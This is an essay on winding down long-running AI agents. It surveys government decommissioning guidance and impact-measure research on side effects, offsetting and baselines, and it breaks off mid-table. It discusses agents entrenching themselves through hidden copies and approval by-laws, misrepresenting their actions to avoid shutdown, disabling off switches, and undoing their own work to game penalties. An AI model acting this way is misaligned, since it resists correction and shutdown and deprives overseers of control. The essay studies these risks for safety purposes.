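# Which lasting effects of an AI agent's work should remain when the agent is wound down

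## What is a wind-down duty, and what does it leave undecided?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting in the world through tools, accounts or other systems. A chatbot asked about train times writes an answer, while an agent may look up the trains, choose one, pay for the ticket and put the journey in a calendar. The line between the two is not sharp. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, finds no consensus on a definition in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It separates two ways in which agents vary: their action-space, which is the range of actions their tools and permissions allow, and their autonomy, which is how far they decide for themselves how to reach the goal.

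An agent that works for a few minutes usually leaves little behind, but one that works for months can leave products, customers, contracts, trained people and running processes. When its work ends, somebody has to decide which of these should stay. Several governments have published guidance on switching agents off, but there does not seem to be a settled doctrine on what should happen to their effects. Four considerations seem relevant: what the task was for, whether anyone can still reverse the effect, whether it works without the agent, and whether the person in charge agreed to it.

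That person, or organisation, is the principal: the one for whom the agent acts and who may instruct, correct and dismiss it. The mandate is the task, powers, limits and term that the principal has given the agent. The term may be a date or the completion of a defined job. It may also be missing, in which case the agent runs until somebody dismisses it. (Computer security has another use for the word "principal", which there means any identity that a system can recognise. An agent with its own cryptographic keys is itself a principal in that vocabulary.)

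Agents with long or open-ended tasks tend to accumulate resources, permissions and relationships. An agent needs a payment account to sell things, and a budget and suppliers who answer its messages to buy them. It also needs standing permissions so that it doesn't have to ask for approval repeatedly throughout the day. Customers get used to its address, and staff get used to consulting it. An agent can acquire all of this by doing its job, without seeking power, and a human manager acquires much the same things.

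*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an organisation that gives its procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files to reduce friction. The organisation reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust them without checking. The agencies worry that an attacker could compromise a minor tool and inherit the power to change contracts and approve payments. Even without an attack, this reliance causes trouble when the agent's mandate ends, because somebody has to find out what depends on the agent. The principal may not have a full list. Agents can create sub-agents and delegate to them, and the agencies warn that operators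 do not always see these chains.

A lasting effect is a change an agent causes that persists after the agent stops acting. Even a short task can have one. *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a hypothetical assistant whose user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. Switching the assistant off at that point, however promptly, would not recover the money.

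### Winding down and stopping

A wind-down duty requires an agent whose mandate is ending to close its work in an orderly way and give up the position it has built up. The phrase is a working label, not a legal term. A departing employee does something similar when she finishes or passes on her open files, returns her keys and stops signing for the firm. An agent passes on its work through a handover, which transfers a result, with the access and knowledge needed to run it, to a person or system the principal has chosen.

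Unlike a wind-down, an emergency stop must take effect at once, even if the work is untidy or the agent does not cooperate. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* treats the two separately. It asks departments to maintain a "kill switch" outside the agent, with a recovery plan for unintended actions, as part of day-to-day operation. A later section covers retiring agents that are no longer needed. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technical standards for AI in the federal government, does not make this separation in the introduction to its addendum on agentic AI. The introduction groups kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning as mechanisms to halt operations rapidly, contain harm and restore the last known safe state.

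The Canadian arrangement seems the better one. If the stop had to wait for an orderly close, an agent with unfinished business would always have a reason to run a little longer. The agent would also often be the main source of information about what was unfinished, which is a problem for a principal who has begun to distrust it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. But if winding down meant only stopping the agent, every retirement would cut off whoever was relying on it that day, even when the agent had done nothing wrong.

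The stop should therefore take precedence. If the agent is stopped before the closing is done, people or another system must do it without the agent's help, which is possible only if the information they need already exists somewhere else. The Government of Canada asks for full logs of an agent's actions in a system that the agent cannot alter. It wants the logs for recovery and audit, but they would work just as well as an inventory for a wind-down.

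### What official guidance requires

Australia has a checklist. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced a general technical standard for government AI in July 2025, with a final phase in which agencies phase out a system in a controlled manner and provide transition plans if necessary. The addendum on agents extends this standard. Its entry on decommissioning starts from the existing rule that agencies must securely decommission or repurpose all computing resources dedicated to the system. For agents, the Digital Transformation Agency adds three things:

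- shut down the processes of each individual agent securely;
- decommission any data or memory specific to the agent;
- properly remove or repurpose all tools, logs and resources unique to each agent.

Everything on this list is part of the agent or its equipment. Choosing whether to remove or repurpose an item might be hard, and the addendum gives no test for deciding.

The general standard, which still applies to agents, goes somewhat further. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40* requires agencies to analyse how decommissioning will affect their operations, stakeholders and compliance obligations, to identify dependencies and any alternatives that would keep a service going. Agencies must also tell employees, partners and users when and why the system will go, address their concerns, and point them to alternative systems. The Australian rules therefore cover effects outside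 the agency, but they deal with what people will lose when the system stops. The statement does not settle which of the changes the system has already made should stay in place.

Canada's instructions on retirement are shorter. Departments should remove the agent's access, archive the records they are required to keep, and document lessons learned. If the human owner leaves before the agent is retired, departments must pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless someone else explicitly takes over ownership and accountability. The guide also recommends reversible actions where feasible, but this is to help departments recover from mistakes, and a successful agent may have changed a great deal by the end of its mandate without making any.

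Newer guidance does not fill the gap. The six-agency document that CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced on 1 May 2026 covers design, development, deployment and operation, but has no retirement phase. Several of its measures would still make retirement easier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and compare it periodically with the agents actually running, which should expose forgotten ones, and to use credentials that expire when a job is complete. IMDA's framework, updated in June 2026, has no heading on retirement in its table of contents either, though it treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as a factor in assessing risk beforehand. Trade advice also focuses on access. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene, a data science executive, recommends giving each agent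 a unique access key and tells administrators to revoke that key with the provider when they retire the agent.

This is understandable, because most of these documents are about security or IT management, where the obvious danger from a retired agent is access that nobody has revoked. They are also written for agents with modest roles. The six cyber agencies recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and the Canadian government thinks tightly scoped internal workflows are usually the best use for them. A checklist of processes, memory and keys may well be enough for an agent that has spent a month sorting files, since it will have few effects beyond its own equipment, but the checklist is inadequate for an agent that has been in charge of something.

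### Agents with an expiry

A duty that begins when an agent's mandate ends can apply only if the mandate does end. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who wrote the 2024 *Atlantic* article "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", has proposed a way to make agents stop. In Zittrain, Frazier and Patja's *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (2024), a podcast interview about the article, he describes agents that people can set going and then forget. Someone could pay for ten years of computing in advance, or give a program enough money to run for a long time, and then disappear. The program would keep running, and anyone who wanted to stop it might have trouble even finding where it was running.

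Zittrain takes his remedy from internet routing. Each packet of data carries a "time to live", a limit on the number of hops it may make between routers. When a packet has used up its hops, the router that receives it discards it, so misdirected packets do not circulate forever. Zittrain suggests that an agent should similarly pause after a certain number of steps until a human revives it. Some kinds of agent might get more steps than others, and a visible label would let outsiders notice an agent with an allowance of a million steps and wonder what it was for.

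Zittrain's proposal is narrower than the word "expiry" suggests. He would limit an agent by steps rather than months, and an agent that reaches the limit goes dormant instead of being retired, so its accounts stay open and its contracts stay in force. The pause would still be useful for a wind-down duty, because it brings back a human who can renew the mandate or end it. For an agent that runs a service around the clock, the pause would also have to come at a convenient moment, or it would cause the disruption that an orderly close is supposed to avoid.

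The other two proposals Zittrain and colleagues discuss are a duty of loyalty to the principal and a kind of licence plate for agents, which would offer a way to reach the process or person behind an agent. The plate might help a principal trace stray copies, but neither proposal deals with what a retired agent leaves in the world.

Computer security has its own version of a limited term. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would bar agents from delegating powers without approval unless the delegation carries an explicit expiry timer and a record of who granted what. When the timer runs out, the access lapses, but the agent may continue. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring and capping how agentic a system is, on dimensions that include independent operation and the persistence of its goals, which would limit the agent's disposition but not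 its period of service.

### A cooperative of bicycle repair shops

An invented case makes the remaining problem easier to see. A cooperative of 40 bicycle repair shops engages an agent, which for twelve months builds and runs an online booking service. The cooperative is the principal and the mandate ends with the twelfth month. On that day the agent leaves:

1. the booking software, in the cooperative's own repository;
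2. 3,000 customers, 240 of whom have repairs open;
3. a manual, and staff whom the agent has trained;
4. a three-year contract with a supplier, which the agent signed within its spending limit;
5. a pricing model that only the agent can retrain;
6. a nightly job that runs under the agent's credentials;
7. a copy of the agent on an outside server;
8. a by-law, which the cooperative adopted at the agent's suggestion, requiring the agent's approval for changes to the software.

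Suppose the cooperative's technician works through the Australian checklist. She shuts down the agent's processes, including the copy on the outside server if she knows about it. She deletes the agent's memory and revokes its credentials, so the nightly job presumably fails. If she also follows the general standard, she looks for dependencies beforehand and warns the customers. She can complete every step without learning whether the cooperative should keep the supplier contract, and the by-law is not an IT resource.

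A wind-down duty can go wrong here in two ways. The first is that it can destroy durable value, meaning a lasting effect that the principal wanted and that serves people without keeping the agent in a position of influence. The cooperative hired the agent to get a booking service, and a duty that removed every trace of the agent's work would leave it without one after a year's expense.

The opposite mistake is to leave the agent's influence in place after the agent has formally gone. This is entrenchment, a lasting effect that makes the agent, its copies or its choices harder to remove or change than the task required. Entrenchment can continue after the agent's last process has stopped, because a choice that nobody else is able or allowed to change still affects how the shops run. It can also happen without bad intent, since an agent may arrange things around itself because that was the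 quickest way to get the service working.

Removing too much is easier to notice than removing too little. The shops will call the next morning if the cooperative removes too much, but if it removes too little, bookings continue as before, perhaps for years, until someone tries to change the software or retrain the pricing model. A principal who learns mainly from complaints will therefore tend to leave things as they are, which suits the customers in the short run but leaves any entrenchment in place. No blanket rule avoids both mistakes. A rule that lets everything stand accepts removing too little, and one that has the agent put everything back, even with an exception for the task itself, risks removing too much.

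## Why not have the agent put everything back except the task itself?

A simple rule would have the agent put everything back except the task itself when its mandate ends. The cooperative would keep its booking service, and the outside copy and the awkward by-law would disappear without anyone having to anticipate them. AI safety researchers have worked for about a decade on a similar rule, that an agent should do its job and disturb nothing else, which required them to define "nothing else" mathematically. They were designing objectives for agents, not instructions for retiring them, and they ran their experiments in small simulated worlds. Even so, their formulas show what an agent would do if it took such a rule literally, which is often not what the cooperative would want.

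### A penalty for changing the world

An impact measure is a formula that scores how far an agent has changed the world, or what anyone can still do in it, so that designers can penalise large changes. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the objective of such an agent as

U = u − μR

Here u is the agent's ordinary goal, such as filtering spam or curing cancer, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets the weight of that penalty. The agent chooses whatever gives the highest U. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper limit that the agent can easily get close to, and R to have no limit. Otherwise a very capable agent might cause an enormous impact to get an enormous score on its goal.

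R needs something to compare the actual world with, which is called the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X for the case where the signal arrives and ¬X for the case where it does not. In one version of the penalty, they describe each possible world w by a long list of values, V_w, covering millions or even billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is then

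R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

which is the largest gap between the probability of any such list with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. The hope is that an agent could not gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities.

Setting μ is difficult. A designer could start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein do not think this is especially safe, because the designer might take a million small steps with no result, and the next step might jump past the useful range into dangerous behaviour. Some tasks may have no useful range, because the mere news that the AI had done something could spread and change a great deal.

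The baseline is a problem for a wind-down even before anyone chooses μ. Without the agent, the 40 shops might still be taking bookings by telephone, or they might have hired a contractor. Armstrong and Levinstein notice a version of this problem, since the builders of their AI would probably just try again if it failed to start. An agent asked to restore the world as it would have been has to guess what other people would have chosen, and the guess gets worse the longer the agent has worked.

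### What counts as doing nothing

Using the world as it was on the agent's first day as the baseline might be easier, since somebody may have a record of it, but it gives the agent a reason to stop changes caused by other people and natural processes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touched the dish. With the first-day baseline and two of the three measures they tried, it took the dish off the belt. A booking agent with the same baseline would have a reason to reverse a year of the cooperative's own decisions.

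Later work therefore mostly uses one of two other baselines. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. This is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, except that an agent that is switched on but idle may still influence people by being there. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. This baseline includes the agent's earlier actions, so the agent is penalized for each action only once, when it takes it.

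The stepwise version needs an addition to catch delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Researchers therefore compare two forecasts, called inaction rollouts. One predicts what would happen if the agent took its latest action and then did nothing, and the other predicts what would happen if it skipped that action too.

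### The vase on the conveyor belt

Offsetting means that an agent cancels the effects of its own earlier actions. Krakovna and colleagues built a second simulated world to show how it can go wrong. A vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward for taking the vase off, and the designer wants it to leave the vase alone after that.

The inaction baseline is the world in which the agent did nothing and the vase broke. An intact vase differs from that baseline, so the agent is penalized if the vase is intact at the end. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent gets a reward of 1 for saving the vase and receives a single penalty of 0.5 at the end if the world differs from the baseline.

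| What the agent does | Reward | Final penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the vase breaks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the vase off and leaves it safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes the vase off, then puts it back to be broken | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent does best by saving the vase, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back, which destroys it. A smaller penalty does not help, because putting the vase back scores higher than leaving it safe by exactly the size of the penalty. The preference disappears only when the penalty is zero. In the actual experiment the reward was 50, and Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that worked best. Several kinds of penalty still led the agent to put the vase back.

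The result holds only if the agent is penalized for taking the vase off the belt. Some of the penalties they tested count only the loss of states that nobody can reach any more. The agent can put a vase back on a belt, so these penalties did not apply to taking it off, and the agent had nothing to offset. The stepwise baseline also solved the problem for every measure they tested. It penalizes the agent for removing the vase when the agent earns the reward, and putting the vase back later does not cancel that penalty.

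An agent with a literal duty to restore the cooperative's world would be in the same position. It would deliver the booking software, collect whatever counts as success, and delete the repository on the last day, because the software wouldn't have existed without the agent. The exception for "the task itself" is meant to prevent this, but whether it does depends on how the task is written down. If the exception covers only the software's existence, the agent could leave the software in place and steer customers back to the telephone until the number of calls matched the baseline.

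### The open door

Sometimes people want offsetting. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that must open the front door of a house to go to a store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent should close the door behind it, which cancels an effect of its own earlier action.

The inaction baseline handles this well. If the agent had done nothing, the door would be shut and the vase whole, so the agent can avoid a penalty by closing the door.

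The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door once it is outside. When the agent opens the door, the forecast of doing nothing afterwards includes a broken vase, so the agent is penalized for the vase at that point, whether or not it later closes the door. One step later the agent is outside, where doing nothing means leaving the door open. The baseline now includes the broken vase, so the agent isn't penalized again for letting it break.

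Suppose the reward for reaching the store is 1, the penalty for the broken vase is 0.5, and the extra step of closing the door subtracts 0.01. With the stepwise baseline, the agent scores 0.5 if it walks away and 0.49 if it closes the door. With the inaction baseline, those scores are 0.5 and 0.99. A stepwise measure that penalizes changes in either direction would be worse still, because it would also penalize the agent for saving the vase, which would count as a new departure from the default.

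Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in their 2018 paper. In 2020 they instead recommended an inaction baseline that starts from the beginning of the task, to catch delayed effects reliably. Neither choice gets both cases right, because the inaction baseline rewards both closing the door and breaking the vase on the belt, while the stepwise baseline removes both incentives.

Today's agents are mostly language models that follow requests, and their designers do not usually give them an explicit penalty of this kind. To close the door, such an agent has to work out a requirement that nobody stated. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models in simulated settings on requests that looked simple but carried requirements the user had not mentioned. The best model met all the requirements in only 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. Agents probably fail less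 often in ordinary use, because the study kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Still, the result suggests that a principal who wants an agent to clean up after itself should say so.

### Undoing the means and keeping the consequences

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) draws a rule from the two cases. The agent should undo states that were instrumental to the task and keep the consequences of completing it. The open door was only a way of getting to the store, but keeping the vase intact was the reason for taking it off the belt. Designers usually reward a sign of completion and give no score to the consequences, even though these are often why they set the task. An impact penalty then counts those consequences as damage.

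This is much better than putting everything back, but for a wind-down, "instrumental" is slightly too broad. Foundations are instrumental to a house, and nobody wants the builder to remove them. The things to remove are leftover means, which the agent made or obtained only to do the task and which the result does not need in order to keep working, just as a finished house does not need its scaffolding.

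Software sometimes allows a clean separation between a task's result and the changes made to produce it. *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, a 2026 paper about agents whose tools change while they work, includes a small test in which an agent's session gains a temporary tool that doubles a number. A call to the tool turns 21 into 42, a separate call writes the answer to a report, and the server then removes the tool. Further calls to the tool fail, but the report still contains the 42. With one tool and one file, it is easy to see that the report does not depend on the tool. After twelve months of work, finding out what depends on what may be most of the job of winding an agent down.

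The rule is also harder to get an agent to follow than to state. Krakovna and colleagues propose keeping the inaction baseline, which leaves offsetting possible, and relying on the task reward to protect the effects that matter. The designer would reward every state in which the task is complete, rather than the act of completing it. In the vase example, the agent would get its reward of 1 only if the vase was still intact at the end. Leaving the vase safe would earn 0.5 as before, but putting it back would now earn 0. The proposal seems reasonable because a designer cannot list everything the agent should avoid but ought to know what the task is.

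Lindner and colleagues object that the states after completion can have harmful side effects of their own. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work might also make it pursue those states despite the harm. They also point out that many tasks have no moment of completion, and the agent earns its reward for them gradually. The cooperative's mandate includes both kinds of task, since the software will be finished at some point but running the service never will be. Finally, an agent that keeps collecting rewards after completing its task has a new reason to prevent its own shutdown.

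That last objection is the most serious for a wind-down duty, because the reward would protect the booking service by giving the agent a reason to resist retirement. A designer could try to fix this by also scoring the state of the world after the shutdown, so that the agent would lose nothing merely by being off. The agent would then resist only if it expected the service to fail without it, but an agent that had made itself indispensable would expect this.

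A different penalty does not obviously remove the problem either. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues also tested a world in which the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent mostly disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost options, but not when it counted gains and losses alike. But Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing gains as well as losses also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes people want.

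Lindner and colleagues suggest another way to tell the two kinds of offsetting apart, using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The designer marks the goal state, and the agent may not interfere with the effects of that state shown in the graph. It may offset everything else. In the vase example, the vase stays whole because it is off the belt, so the agent must leave it whole. In the door example, the open door comes before the goal, so the agent may close it. This method only works if somebody has the graph and the task has a goal state. Lindner and colleagues leave extending it to other tasks as an open problem.

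### The search for a better baseline

In 2021 Lindner and colleagues called for a new baseline that would allow desirable offsetting while preventing the undesirable kind. None seems to have appeared in work from 2025 and 2026. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reuses the stepwise inaction baseline and penalizes only changes for the worse. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), in its review of the field, still describes the usual baseline as often one in which the agent takes no action.

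Overman and Bayati (2026) come closest to an alternative in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They have several weaker overseers score each action the agent is considering, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a default action at the same moment. The default may be doing nothing, or it may be the action that minimises some known measure of harm. If somebody had already recorded that open doors are harmful in windy weather, closing the door could be the default, and an agent standing outside would have a reason to do it. But that reason would come mostly from the measure of harm, and a rule about putting things back was attractive partly because it seemed to need no such measure.

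Another difficulty is that doing nothing can cause harm when an agent runs something continuously. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. They conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that nobody yet knows how to design one in general for tasks that need continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues instead want the baseline to represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent does not try to prevent outcomes it did not cause.

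For a wind-down, Lindner and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. On the last day, 240 of the cooperative's customers have open repairs. If the agent just stops, some of those repairs will presumably go wrong. Compared with that default, almost anything the agent does on its last day will look harmless.

### People should notice that their cars are pink

Even if an agent could separate means from consequences perfectly, it would still have to decide which consequences to leave alone. In *Low impact*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines telling a powerful AI to paint all cars pink while changing as little else as possible. People should notice that their cars are pink, so the AI should not alter their eyesight to make the street look the same as before. Similarly, if an AI cures cancer, the death rate should fall, and the AI should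 not kill people to return it to its old level. Yudkowsky calls such effects allowed consequences. They are often the reason someone gives the instruction, even though they aren't stated in it.

The obvious fix, exempting everything that follows from the accomplished task, would exempt too much. Suppose the AI painted the cars pink with paint made of tiny self-replicating machines, which keep copying themselves after the job is done. The copying also follows from the accomplished task, so the exemption covers it and whatever the machines consume.

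The causal graph that Lindner and colleagues suggest might help here, depending on how someone draws it. If the goal state is "the cars are pink", people noticing is an effect of the colour, while the copying is an effect of the choice of paint, which was a means. If the goal state is "the cars have this paint on them", the copying is an effect of the goal and the agent must leave it alone. Both describe the finished job fairly. A designer who prefers the first has probably already thought about which effects are welcome.

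On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers a test that would not depend on anyone's values: the agent would keep the consequences that most ways of doing the task share. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice, and only a few lead to runaway copying. Yudkowsky is not confident in this test. Somebody would have to define "most" rigorously over all possible ways of doing a task, and the definition might have unexpected results. The test also gives the wrong answer when the typical consequence is bad. An AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if the typical way of shutting one down releases some.

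That leaves the plain explanation that we approve of people noticing their cars but not of the machines eating the neighbours, which is a value judgement. Researchers turned to impact measures largely because they hoped "change little" would be simpler to teach an AI than "do nothing bad". Most of that advantage is gone if an agent has to understand the second before it can apply the first. Yudkowsky thinks a value-neutral distinction is difficult but might still be possible.

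Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a more ordinary case. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant, and its designer penalises it for the mass of waste it releases. The AI may choose a process that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen. No value of μ fixes this, because the penalty depends only on mass.

Naiff and Goel (2023) are more hopeful in *Low-impact agency*. They accept that any useful measure of impact has to reflect what people care about, but they expect people to agree more readily on whether a change is large than on whether it is good. A cautious designer could count a change as large if any person would. This seems right and would help find the effects that deserve attention, but somebody would still have to decide which to keep. In Yudkowsky's similar fallback, people could approve a short list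 of welcome effects in advance, and the agent could ask its operators about any other large ones.

One shop in the cooperative might have laid off its receptionist because bookings had moved online. Almost any booking service could have had this effect, so it passes the test of typical consequences, and it follows from the goal however one draws the graph. Under both tests, the agent would leave the layoff alone. That is probably right, since reversing it would mean interfering with the shop's own staffing, but passing the tests does not show that the cooperative wanted the layoff.

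### Exempting a named result

Armstrong and Levinstein have a more modest way of letting a low-impact AI be useful. They name the one thing through which the AI may change the world, and penalise its influence by every other route. In their example this is a message, O. A second system produces a random message if the AI is off, so that a message exists in either case. The penalty then compares the two worlds given the same message:

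R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

People do the same things because of the message in both worlds, so those effects cancel out in the comparison. If the agent has also copied itself to another computer, that happens only in the world where the agent was on, so the agent is penalized for it.

Armstrong and Levinstein stress that the exemption does not make the message itself any safer. It confines the risk to the output, which can still be very dangerous. This limit matters more for an agent that has worked for months, because its output may consist of a code base, thousands of emails and a contract rather than a single message. An agent could make the booking software secretly depend on it, and the exemption would cover that dependence.

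Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a variant that exempts a verified success instead of the content of the output. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and its owners later announce that this stock did better than all the others. Without the AI, a random choice would have led to the same announcement one time in a thousand. The penalty compares the world in which the AI gave good advice with the world in which the owners chose the best stock by luck, so the AI may make its owners rich but may not otherwise make the world look different.

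One could extend this idea to a wind-down by comparing the agent's world with one in which the cooperative had obtained an equally good booking service from an ordinary contractor. That contractor would also have left software behind, and probably a manual, but not a copy of itself on an outside server, and a by-law requiring its approval for every change would have been very odd. This world is easier to imagine than one in which nobody did anything for a year. The comparison still depends on somebody's idea of an ordinary contractor, and some ordinary contractors make themselves hard to replace.

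### The booking software and the nightly job

The first effect on the cooperative's list, the booking software in its own repository, is a clear case under the rule from Lindner and colleagues. The cooperative engaged the agent to produce that software, so the agent should leave it in place, along with the ordinary consequences of having it, such as fewer phone calls.

Whether the sixth effect, the nightly job that runs under the agent's credentials, should remain depends on what the job does. If it only refreshes test data that the agent used while building the service, it is a leftover means and somebody should delete it. If it sends customers reminders about the next day's appointments, the service needs the job, and only the agent's credentials are left over. A technician who revokes the credentials and lets the job fail has removed part of the result along with the means. She should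 first move the job to an account that belongs to the cooperative, and then revoke the agent's access. The rule works better if she applies it to the job and the credentials separately.

The timing of the undoing also matters. An agent that has to undo a year's leftovers at the end needs to keep its access until then, and if the principal stops it early, the leftovers remain. Naiff and Goel think that offsetting is often good over a short period, as with the door, but that reversing old changes may cause severe harm because other people may have made decisions based on them. They see some merit in a compromise in which the agent plans over a limited window and uses the start of that window as its baseline. The agent would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to reverse what it did a year ago.

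The cooperative's agent should therefore delete each test job in the same week it finishes using the job. If it comes across the job again in the twelfth month, it should check whether any of the shops has started using the job's output to order parts before deleting it.

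## Does it matter whether an effect can be reversed?

Reversibility is how fully people can still restore an earlier state, or an equivalent one, and how much money and effort that would take. A principal who can still reverse an effect does not have to decide about it on the agent's last day. If the cooperative dislikes the layout of its booking page, it can change the layout in the spring. Effects that will be hard to change later need more thought now. This suggests leaving the reversible effects alone and examining the others, rather than undoing everything.

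Almost everything an agent does in a year is irreversible in some strict sense, and the principal wanted some of those effects. This is a problem for the rule, which is attractive because it seems to replace the question of whether an effect is good with whether it can be reversed.

### Getting back to the start

The simplest test asks whether the agent could return to the state it started from. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues wrote the reachability of a state y from a state x as

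R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over everything the agent could choose to do. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.9² = 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the starting state, so it is 0.19 if the agent needs two steps to return there and 1 if it cannot return.

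A designer could prohibit irreversible effects outright, but then the agent could never make an omelette, because nobody can unbreak an egg. A penalty is more flexible, since a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs it. But breaking the first egg already incurs the maximum penalty, so setting fire to the kitchen afterwards adds nothing to it. Once a task requires an irreversible step, the penalty no longer distinguishes small losses from large ones.

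The cooperative's agent would make the original state of the world impossible to restore on its first morning, when it sent a customer the first confirmation email, because nobody can unsend an email. The test would give that email the same score as the loss of every customer record.

### Counting what the agent can still reach

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in the same paper, looks at every state instead of only the first one. For each state, it compares how easily the agent could get there now with how easily it could have got there from the baseline, or default world. It then averages the losses. In a world without chance, the loss for a single state is

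max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n)

where n′ is the number of steps to that state by default and n is the number of steps now. With γ = 0.9, the possible cases look like this:

| Steps by default (n′) | Steps now (n) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.46 |
| 2 | out of reach | 0.81 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| out of reach | any number | 0 |

The last row matters when other people are around. If a diner is going to eat the sushi anyway, states with uneaten sushi are out of reach by default, so the agent has no reason to save it. The fourth row shows that the agent gets no credit for making a state easier to reach.

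This measure separates small losses from large ones, but not quite as a person would. Suppose a room contains four vases, each either whole or broken, which makes 16 possible states. While all the vases are whole, the agent can reach all 16 states, because it can break any combination of the vases. Breaking one vase rules out the eight states in which that vase is whole, so with γ = 1 the loss is 8/16, or 0.5. Breaking all four rules out 15 states, a loss of about 0.94. Breaking the first vase therefore adds more to the loss than breaking the other three combined, though few owners would weigh the vases this way.

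The oddity comes from giving every state the same weight. The cooperative has an enormous number of possible wordings for its reminder emails and only a few possible suppliers, so an equal count would mostly reflect the emails.

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues justified counting options by arguing that side effects matter because people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. If an agent breaks a vase, for example, nobody can later put flowers in it. Their future-task method assumes that the agent will receive one more task, drawn at random, whose goal is some state of the world. The agent gets a larger bonus the sooner it could reach that goal. Testing whether the agent can return to the starting state is a special case in which the only possible future task is to restore that state.

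The bonus alone would give the agent a reason to take food from someone who is eating it, since a future task might need the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary second agent that starts from the default world. Both agents head for the goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The bonus is γ^max(n, n′), so it shrinks if the real agent is slower than the default one but doesn't grow if it is faster. The shortfall is the same max(0, γ^n′ − γ^n) as before. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance, and left other worlds for later work.

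### Boxes and coins

The experiments in the 2020 paper used small learning programs on grids as agents, so they are dated, but they are still a useful comparison of the simple test with its successor. An agent could move in four directions or stay still, and it earned a reward of 1 for each goal it reached, such as a coin it collected.

There were five grids. In Sushi, the mistake was to take the dish off the belt. In Vase, the shortest path went through a vase. In Box, a box blocked the way. The agent could push it into a corner, where it would stay for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. It could push the box back from the right, but would end up on the other side of it, so neither option let it return to the exact starting state. Soko-coin-2 and Soko-coin-3 had two and three coins, with as many boxes, and the agent could save time by leaving boxes where nobody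 could move them again. Collected coins vanished, so the task always included an irreversible step.

Krakovna and colleagues compared agents that had no bonus, a bonus for being able to return to the start, or the future-task bonus. They tried the future-task bonus with and without the default world, and either calculated it exactly or trained a small neural network to estimate it. For each agent they chose the strongest bonus that still let it earn its full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the learned versions. The table gives the average number of mistakes per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, across 10 random seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the learned ones.

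| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin-2 | Soko-coin-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
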